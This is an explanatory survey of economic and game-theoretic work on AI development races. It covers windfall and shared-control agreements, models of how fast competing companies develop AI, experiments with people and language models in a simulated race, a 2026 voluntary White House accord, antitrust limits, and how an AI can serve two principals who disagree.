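*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) offers some independent support for the idea that the size of the prize matters. Its simulated teams collect a small gain in each round and a large prize at the end, and they copy whichever strategy does best. When the prize far outweighs the small gains, most teams end up ignoring safety unless disaster is very likely. If skipping precautions makes a team one and a half times as fast, everyone would be better off taking precautions once the probability of disaster is above 33 per cent, but the teams end up taking them only when it is above 78 per cent. A smaller final prize would make the gains in each round count for more, although the paper did not test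 a sharing agreement.

### How much companies have offered

The windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched works like a progressive income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that. In their example, a company that makes $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion owes about $488 billion.

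That donation is very large, but it is less than 10 per cent of the profit. If t is about 0.1 in the example above, the risk falls only from 67 to 64 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues did not design these rates to slow a race, and a clause meant to do that would need much higher rates.

Existing pledges are also small by this standard. Anthropic has promised 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI is exploring ways to share its profits, as Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (2026). If both teams in the example gave up 5 per cent, the risk would be 65 per cent.

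Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that is closer to the worked case. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the stock it collects into a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). But a domestic law would not reduce what an American company could lose to a foreign rival outside the fund.

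### If the prize is control

So far the prize has been money. Bova and colleagues assume only that it is divisible and that one part is as good as another, and they suggest it could also be market share or economic power. If the prize is control of the AI system, t is the share of decisions that the winner hands to a joint council, and d is how much worse the teams consider the council's decisions than their own. In the worked case, the winner would make half of all decisions alone and leave the rest to a council whose decisions either team values 80 per cent as much as its own.

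This reading covers the fear of what a rival could do if it won, which a share of the profits would not remove. O'Keefe and colleagues later suggested that companies could even pay with non-voting shares.

But control does not divide the way money does. A company that keeps 51 per cent of its profits is only slightly richer than one that keeps 49 per cent, while a party with 51 per cent of the votes may be able to decide everything. Some decisions also matter much more than others, so a winner could hand over 90 per cent of them and keep the few that concern weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that dividing a prize is the right way to think about races in which the winner may suddenly become far more powerful than everyone else.

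Joint control can also destroy part of the prize, because a deadlocked council may do nothing with the system. Suppose the council works so badly that d is 0.8 instead of 0.2. Giving it half the decisions still lowers the risk, to about 60 per cent, but each team's expected payoff falls from 0.17 to 0.14, so neither would agree to it. Sharing would leave the teams better off only if they handed over more than about 93 per cent of the decisions, and handing over all of them would raise each team's expected payoff only to 0.2.

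Spending a windfall poses a similar problem. If the winner's chief executive chooses where the money goes, that power is another reason to win. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises this concern. One reader pointed out in the comments that the original proposals would instead send the money to a trust outside the developer's control.

The model leaves out the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for a decisive military technology makes war between great powers more likely. In the model, a team that is about to lose can only cut its precautions, but a state in that position could also attack.

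### Whether a team would withdraw during the race

A team may find a promise to share the prize less attractive once it learns that it is ahead. Bova and colleagues tested this by comparing an early clause, which teams sign before they know their capabilities, with a late one, which they sign once everyone knows who leads.

They found that leaders rarely want to drop the clause. In the worked case, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has to race with a safety of 0.2 if there is no clause, so its expected payoff is 0.2. With the clause, the second team has less reason to overtake, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.36. Success is then worth only 0.9 to the leader, but its expected payoff rises to 0.32.

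The leader would do better without the clause only if its lead were greater than 0.9. It would then be almost completely safe even without the clause, so it would be giving up part of the prize for very little extra safety. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1 per cent of races have a lead that large.

A leader may still ask for better terms. If the teams have pledged the whole prize and the leader turns out to be ahead by 0.5, it needs to give up only about 56 per cent to make complete safety possible. Bova and colleagues accept that such a leader would want to weaken the clause, but point out that it would still prefer the original clause to none, as long as it does not dislike the shared use too much.

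They conclude that an early clause is credible and that a late one is often easier to negotiate. Others are less hopeful about waiting. In their full report, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues expect companies to become less willing to sign once they have a clear prospect of a windfall, because the promise then costs them more. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such agreements to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house.

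The two sides disagree because they expect the leader to get different things in return. In the model, a leader with a close rival still needs that rival to hold back, and the clause secures that restraint. A leader that is far ahead, or that doesn't think its own system is dangerous, gains much less from the clause.

### Whether the winner would pay

The finding about withdrawal applies to a team that is still racing. Once a team has won and its system works, it no longer faces the risk of disaster that the clause was meant to reduce. It has already benefited from the other team's restraint, and paying cannot secure any more.

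In the worked case, a winner that honors its promise ends up with 0.9, while one that keeps everything has 1. In general, breaking the promise is worth td to the winner, before any punishment. The temptation is small in the worked case because the teams like the causes they agreed to support. If the winner instead owes its rivals half of all decisions and considers joint decisions much worse than its own (d = 0.8), breaking the promise is worth 0.4.

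An ordinary company would have to weigh that gain against lawsuits, angry employees and the loss of future partners. A company or state with overwhelming power might have little to fear from any of these. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings. They reply that teams have so much to gain from a clause that they have a powerful incentive to find a credible way to commit to it. But two teams can both want a binding promise and have no way to make one.

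A sharing clause does less to reduce the risk if the teams doubt, while they are still racing, that the winner will pay. If both teams in the worked case think there is only an even chance that the winner will hand over the half it promised, they behave as if it had promised a quarter, and the risk is about 58 per cent instead of 45. If they are sure the winner won't pay, the risk is 67 per cent, as it would be with no clause.

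In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company that owed money under the clause would, by definition, be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggested choosing courts with a wide reach, and giving the bodies that distribute the money an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that might help the company in court. They admitted that the clause could not prevent such abuses completely.

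A promise may be hard to enforce even if the courts remain independent. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student who shelved the project in 2023, argues that a developer that keeps its promise must pay, for example, 10 per cent of its profits above some level, while one that breaks it only risks having to pay that amount plus legal fees. Breaking the promise is therefore cheaper on average unless the developer is nearly certain to lose in court.

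Until a windfall happened, judges might also dismiss it as too speculative to justify large damages. A developer could also sell or license its technology to a buyer that had not signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit under the clause, so the developer would gain nothing by selling unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the developer. That works only if a court can make the developer hand over the money, which is the point in dispute.

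Both the student and O'Keefe's group see some advantage in shares. A public fund that already owns half of a company doesn't have to wait for the winner to donate. But share ownership is also a legal right, so an owner with no votes and no control over the computers would depend on the same courts if the company stopped paying dividends.

States have an even harder problem, because no court stands above them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which will dominate. AI systems would help each side bind itself, and third parties would help enforce the deal. Hammond and colleagues agree that AI agents might serve as commitment devices, but warn that a commitment nobody can undo could also make extortion and brinkmanship more dangerous. A state can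 let even a formal promise lapse, as the United States did with Britain's right to consent to the use of the atomic bomb.

Rivals could rely less on a promise about the end of the race if they exchanged something during it. *The IAEA Solution* models a technological competition in which the weaker party agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Either can stop cooperating if the other does, so the pact can sometimes hold without a court to enforce it. This works only while the leader would still lose something if the weaker party started racing again.

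## Competing AI companies in 2026: models, experiments and a voluntary accord

In the two-team model, each team chooses its precautions only once, whereas real AI companies compete for years and can choose how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies choosing their speed and works out how much of their hurry comes from the prize for arriving early. An agreement to share control of the most powerful AI, whoever builds it first, would remove that prize, so the model gives a rough idea of how much such an agreement could slow a race.

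### Three companies and one danger

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research that makes its AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 per cent. Each company chooses a share for capability research, which stays fixed for the whole period. If it chooses 50 per cent, the period lasts 18 months.

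The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. A company adds to this danger every month it runs a powerful system and each time it trains a stronger one with unknown properties. A year of safety research cuts both risks by almost two-thirds at every later stage. A company that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends more months there. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra time unless the companies are already moving extremely slowly.

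A catastrophe at one company ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company ends up with a business worth, say, 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3, which represents commercial leadership. Arriving early raises a company's chance of winning the prize, from one-third if all three arrive together to 55 per cent if it arrives a year before both rivals.

### The hurdle for a month's delay

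Gan defines the *hurdle* as the smallest cut in total hazard that makes one more month of delay worthwhile to whoever decides, such as a company. The *total hazard* is the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. For example, a risk of 1 per cent a month for a year gives a total hazard of 12 per cent and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent.

A common rule sets the same speed limit for all three companies. They wait together, so no company's chance of winning the prize changes. Their only loss is that everything they hope to gain arrives a month later. Gan puts this loss at 0.25 per cent of the value of those gains, so that is the hurdle.

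Now suppose that each company decides alone, but a lottery picks the winner, so moving faster brings no advantage. A company that waits still loses 0.25 per cent. Its rivals are just as exposed to its mistakes as it is, so they get two-thirds of the benefit of its delay and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore in the company's own interest only if the total benefit is at least 0.75 per cent, three times its loss.

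In a race, a company that waits a month also lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 per cent. With a prize of 3, its expected value falls by about 0.05. That is about 2.5 per cent of the 2 it could expect before the delay (1 from its business and 1 from its one-third chance of the prize). Adding the 0.25 per cent for waiting gives 2.75 per cent. Its rivals still get two-thirds of the benefit, so the hurdle is three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

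For any number of companies N, the hurdle in a race is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds (0.075 in the main case), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (here one-half). A racing company would turn down a delay that cut the hazard by 8 per cent, although a common rule would accept one that cut it by a thirtieth as much.

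### How fast the companies go

The companies slow down until a further month of delay no longer clears the hurdle. With Gan's numbers, that gives the following results.

| Who sets the pace | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company, with a prize for speed | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
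| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The research shares in the middle rows are tiny because each company's computing power is assumed to double every six months, whatever the company does. A company that halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent arrives after about 22 months instead of 18, because it does more of its research later, with more computers. To delay its arrival by several years, it has to stop research almost completely. The last row may be more realistic, since few governments or shareholders would accept a delay of more than four years. A delay of one year still removes 28 percentage points of risk.

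The probability of catastrophe also depends on how many companies are racing. It is 53 per cent with two companies instead of three, and 81 per cent with four or five. This is an argument for mergers, though they would also add to Forethought's worry about coups.

These figures belong to a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of κ that makes three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and did not measure how much a head start is worth. The analysis therefore starts from a fast race and calculates how strong the competition for the prize would have to be to produce it.

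The common rule is best for the companies, but it may not be best for everyone else. Gan leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which would favour going faster, and the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour going even more slowly.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Removing the prize for speed lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, while a common rule would lower it to 6 per cent. By this estimate, competition for the prize accounts for 91 per cent of the risk that a common rule would remove.

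But the companies also hurry because each ignores the danger it creates for the other two. If that were fixed first, for instance by making each company pay for the danger it imposes on its rivals, they would still compete for the prize, but the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. Removing the prize would then lower it to 6 per cent, and this second step would account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the reduction.

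The order of the fixes matters because each cause multiplies the other's effect. A company that bears only a third of the harm from its own speed gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize, than if it bore all the harm. Fixing either cause first therefore brings most of the improvement, and fixing the other adds less. Strict liability for danger might thus achieve a good part of what shared control would, if courts could enforce it on a company that had caused a catastrophe or was about to.

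The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe in an all-out race. A common rule would then lower that probability to about 4 per cent. Removing the prize for speed accounts for 69 per cent of that improvement if it comes first and 20 per cent if it comes second, an average of 44 per cent. The hurdle for a racing company falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent.

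The explanation no longer holds if the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent. The companies would then spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a prize for speed, because they would lose more by waiting than they would gain. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan expects the probability in an all-out race to be higher than these general estimates. Still, agreeing to share the prize would give company leaders who believed the survey figures little reason to slow down.

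### What sharing control would change

Gan does not discuss shared control, but the case without a prize for speed describes one version of it. The three companies could agree to jointly control the most advanced system and divide its benefits equally. Each could then expect 2 regardless of who builds it first, as in the lottery. If they all trust the agreement, the probability of catastrophe is 12 per cent instead of 75.

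Under that agreement they would share control of how to use the system, but each would still decide alone how fast to build it. If they also decided the pace together, under a common rule, the probability would fall to 6 per cent. In Gan's main case, most of the benefit comes from sharing what the winner gets, and a smaller part from sharing decisions during the race.

Partial sharing also helps. In one of Gan's checks, the prize is a quarter of everything at stake instead of half, which is mathematically the same as dividing half of the original prize equally. The companies then use about 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 49 per cent. In the two-team model of Armstrong and colleagues, giving up half of the prize lowered the risk from 67 to 45 per cent. The effects are similar in size even though the two models differ in almost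 every detail, which is mildly reassuring.

The figure is also 49 per cent if the companies promise to share everything but think there is only an even chance that the winner will do so.

These results favour sharing in two ways. They assume that joint control destroys none of the prize, so a deadlocked council would make the agreement less attractive. They also assume three equal companies. A company already a year ahead would be giving up a 55 per cent chance of the whole prize for a third of it, and might refuse. On the other hand, the model counts only accidents and leaves out how a winner might abuse its power, which joint control is also meant to prevent.

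A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If one of the three adopts the rule's slow pace, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57 per cent. This reduction is large, but it is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve, and the company that slows down gives up much of its chance of winning.

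Gan finds one other way to end the race. If every company immediately published all its discoveries about capability, nobody could get ahead, and any research would increase the danger for everybody equally. The companies would go no faster than under a common rule. They would share access but not control. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read whatever was published. Gan's model also leaves out deliberate misuse, the danger that made Forethought want only a few trusted bodies to have the most dangerous abilities.

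### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose their pace once and cannot react to one another. A voluntary pledge to go slowly fails because each company would gain by breaking it and no rival could respond. Companies that can see what the others are doing might be able to hold back without a binding rule.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two companies would stop voluntarily.

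In the model, both companies develop AI at the same speed until they stop, and a company that has stopped can't start again. Only development is dangerous, so a company that stops still earns money from what it has already built. A disaster at either company ends the profits of both.

If another month of development would permanently raise a company's profits by 3 per cent provided its rival stood still, and carried a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the company would continue. As development becomes more dangerous or less profitable, the risk eventually exceeds the gain. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues beyond that point, because a company that stops knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone.

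This limits the race without a treaty or a court, but it does not make the race safe. The companies may go much further than they would if they could agree to stop together, and they never stop earlier than a monopolist would.

The limit can disappear if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The company that stops may fall behind for a long time in the meantime, so it may be rational for both to carry on until disaster strikes. Faster detection removes that possibility, but each company would still prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

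The outcome also depends on how strongly each company suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops, whatever happens. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. In the moderate case, better detection can at first do harm, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. The companies have good reason to stop first again only when detection becomes very fast.

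Fudenberg and Koh give the companies more freedom in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, letting them speed up, slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether the companies will *pace* themselves, meaning go no faster than safety research allows.

Pacing slows the companies' profit growth. Suppose two equally advanced companies would increase their profits by 4 per cent a month at full speed and by 2 per cent at the speed of safety research. Both are then better off pacing if racing carries the equivalent of a constant risk above 2 per cent a month. However, they may race even when pacing would be better for both. At low levels of danger, racing is the only equilibrium of the kinds studied. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the outcome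 depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

Faster safety research and more patient companies both make pacing easier to sustain. But the companies might still race even if safety research advanced almost as fast as they could.

In reality, companies often have better models in-house than the ones they have released. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before rivals can see a company's progress, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a company that speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that information makes races more dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can use what they learn to reward restraint and respond to a breach.

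Shared control could help with this even without a veto. A joint body with access to each company's best internal models could tell the others whether a company was holding back. At intermediate levels of danger, it could also help them settle on pacing when each might otherwise expect a race.

### People in a simulated race

The models assume that companies calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company. Their analysis covers 338 people.

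In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had always played unsafe had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything.

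The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people in the 90 per cent group to play unsafe less often than people in the 60 per cent group, and people who liked gambling in a separate test to play unsafe more often. They found no statistically significant evidence for either prediction.

The title's finding about falling behind is fragile and comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players had played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, so players who were behind acted less safely. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also did not hold for players who had just played unsafe themselves.

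The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. When the players were level, a player who had just played safe had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of playing unsafe next if the opponent had just played unsafe. This supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals react to one another, though it doesn't prove that one move caused the next. It also suggests that a single reckless company could lead others to abandon their restraint.

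The rules explain much of the unsafe play. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe every round earns 9 points from the rounds and half of the prize, for a total of 59. A single unsafe move is enough to win outright and earn 110.4 points. Even in the 90 per cent group, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so its expected payoff is about 99 points.

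If the players had always split the prize equally, the same unsafe move would have brought 60.4 points with the same 10 per cent risk, for an expected payoff of about 54. Playing safe would then have been better, as it would in the 60 per cent group. The experiment didn't test an equal split, so we don't know whether real people would have slowed down. It also made each winner bear only its own risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the losers too.

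### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were relatively cautious, at 22 and 33 per cent. People as a group used a much wider variety of strategies than any single model.

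Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was in the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. But when the researchers described its company's executive as fond of risk, it played unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85 per cent of the time, whatever its position.

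These choices probably don't reflect an understanding of the race. In a separate audit, Pham and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. They did not run this audit on the seven main models. The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how company leaders would act. They are better evidence that if a company let AI agents set its pace, the results could vary widely with the model or instructions it used.

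### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers of safety checks. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president emphasised that day that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

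The accord originally contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on several with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | Who does the checking | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | The company | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
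| A team that makes sure the controls work | The company's own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An external audit | An auditor that the company hires | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the audit |
| Oversight by the board | An independent committee of the company's own board | First review by 31 January 2027, if possible |

The board's deadline is only a target. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

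*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, and the companies do not audit one another. The accord does not require them to publish the audit results, and it contains no penalties.

An external auditor may still notice a danger that the company's own staff have missed or would rather not report, and an independent committee will find bad news harder to ignore if it arrives in writing. But nobody outside the company gains a say in its decisions. An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it and perhaps resign, and the company can still release the model. Under an approval rule, the release would need the auditor's consent.

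The accord also puts no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects the race to stay as fast as before, because each company has as much to gain from getting ahead. The accord's audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. This assumes that the companies respond by speeding up, putting 75 per cent of their computing power into capability research. If they did not speed up, the probability would fall further. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety research, it would be 4 per cent.

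Gan assumes that audits work only by increasing safety research or making it more productive. Audits might also shorten the delay that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if auditors told each company how far its rivals had got with unreleased models. The accord would need different disclosure rules for this, and companies would be reluctant to let rivals learn so much about their research.

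### Antitrust law

The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Even this may raise antitrust concerns, according to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. A shared rule on the speed of development would be much more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge than a safety standard, because companies that compete by building better AI would be agreeing to build it more slowly.

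In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

Much safety work needs no agreement between companies. A company can test its own models more thoroughly or hire an auditor without asking its rivals, but it needs their agreement to set a common pace of development.

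American antitrust law generally allows competitors to act alike if each decides independently. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models do this, each slowing down because it can see that the other has. In practice, though, companies build trust by telling one another what they intend to do, and plaintiffs could cite those statements as evidence of an agreement.

The law does leave some room for cooperation. Under Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, instead of condemning them outright. Gan suggests treating agreements about safety and the pace of research differently from agreements about prices or output. A common rule would leave companies more computing power for serving customers, who would get more of the existing AI but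 wait longer for better AI. Because the model has no prices, Gan does not claim that customers would be better off or that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

An exemption would let companies lawfully agree on how fast to develop AI, but they could use the same meetings to keep out newcomers or divide up customers. Even an honest agreement on speed could protect the companies that are already ahead, as critics of a slowdown have warned.

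Congress could avoid part of this problem by setting the pace itself. Companies don't need to agree with one another to obey a law, and a law would also bind a company that would otherwise break a pledge. The accord's text allows its four layers to become law, but Gan points out that each company would still be free to choose its own speed. An American limit would not bind developers abroad, which is one reason some people propose joint international development instead.

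## One AI serving two principals who disagree

Two countries or companies that develop an AI system together have to decide what it should do when they want different things. If they instruct it jointly, the answer depends on whether they also disagree about the facts.

### Fixed weights for principals who share beliefs

Economists represent how much a person values an outcome with a number called *utility*. A policy is a complete plan for what the AI will do in every situation. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. If the principals choose a policy that isn't Pareto-optimal, they miss a change that would help at least one of them and hurt neither.

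In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members agree on the probability of every outcome. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, summarise it. If the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects its members' unanimous preferences, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. An AI with two principals would therefore maximise the expected value of

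w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. If a project is worth 10 to one government and −4 to another, an AI that gives them equal weight goes ahead, because the sum is 3. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 the sum is −0.5, and it doesn't. The governments would have to negotiate only over the weights.

### A bet about a cake

Fixed weights are no longer enough when the principals have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a small example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

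An even split gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. This is in effect a bet on the colour, and both prefer it to sharing.

A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20.

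| Alice's weight | What the robot does, whatever the colour | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly one-third or two-thirds, two of the options tie, and the robot could choose between them based on the colour. Even then, one person never gets more than half a cake, so no fixed weighting gives both of them 27.

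### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell proved what a Pareto-optimal agent must do instead. Let o stand for everything the agent has observed so far and a for everything it has done. Its next action must maximise

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁ + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂.

Here P₁(o | a) is the probability the first principal's original beliefs assigned to those observations, given the agent's actions. E₁ is the utility the first principal would expect from the next action after updating those beliefs on the observations. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for the second principal. Every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule for some pair of starting weights, and the result extends to any number of principals.

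The agent judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs about the world, and it multiplies each principal's weight by how well those beliefs predicted what the agent has observed.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, they are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob, so the AI gives it all to Alice.

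If the predictions are 60 and 40 per cent, a red cake raises Alice's weight only to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake then scores 18, less than splitting it, so the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Alice and Bob would both prefer this, because the bet is worth only 18 to each of them.

Small disagreements can shift the weights a lot over time. Suppose Alice gives each of a long series of independent events a 60 per cent chance and Bob gives each a 40 per cent chance. Every event that happens multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and every one that doesn't divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal weights and 30 of the first 50 events happen, Alice will have about 58 times Bob's weight, leaving him with less than 2 per cent of the total. The weights would stabilise sooner if Bob learned from the outcomes, since his predictions would then move closer to Alice's.

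### The proof with an imaginary coin

The proof needs only three steps.

1. The principals can let the agent choose between policies at random. A graph of every pair of expected utilities they could reach is therefore a shape with no dents, and the Pareto-optimal policies lie on its outer edge. Each of them maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some weights, with each principal's expectation based on that principal's own beliefs.
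2. Now imagine a coin that lands heads with probability w₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and only Alice's utility counts. If it lands tails, the same is true of Bob. An agent that cannot see the coin has an expected utility of exactly w₁E₁ + w₂E₂. The problem of serving two principals has become the problem of serving one, in an uncertain world.
3. For such an agent, everything it observes is evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, the chance of heads after an observation is proportional to w₁ times the probability that Alice gave to that observation. The shifting weights in the theorem are these revised probabilities.

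If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no observation is evidence about the coin, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula holds as a special case.

The agent acts as if the facts could settle whose wishes matter. The principal who predicts better gains influence over the agent's aims as well as its forecasts, which Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, admits is a little counterintuitive. Suppose two governments start with equal weights, and one puts the chance of a serious AI accident this year at 50 per cent while the other puts it at 10 per cent. If the accident happens, the first government's weight rises to 83 per cent. That seems sensible for decisions about safety, but the same weight would also apply to decisions about trade and borders.

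### Why a bet might prevent a race

Critch and Russell hope that rivals offered policies like this one will share a system instead of racing to build their own. For example, if Alice and Bob could each expect 23 from owning a separate robot, they would turn down an even split worth 20 to each of them but accept the bet, which each expects to be worth 27.

By the same reasoning, overconfidence could encourage cooperation instead of preventing it. The two companies in the opening example saw no advantage in sharing control equally because each was certain it would win an all-out race. But both might agree to a careful joint project that later gave control to whichever company had the better design, since each would expect its own design to be better.

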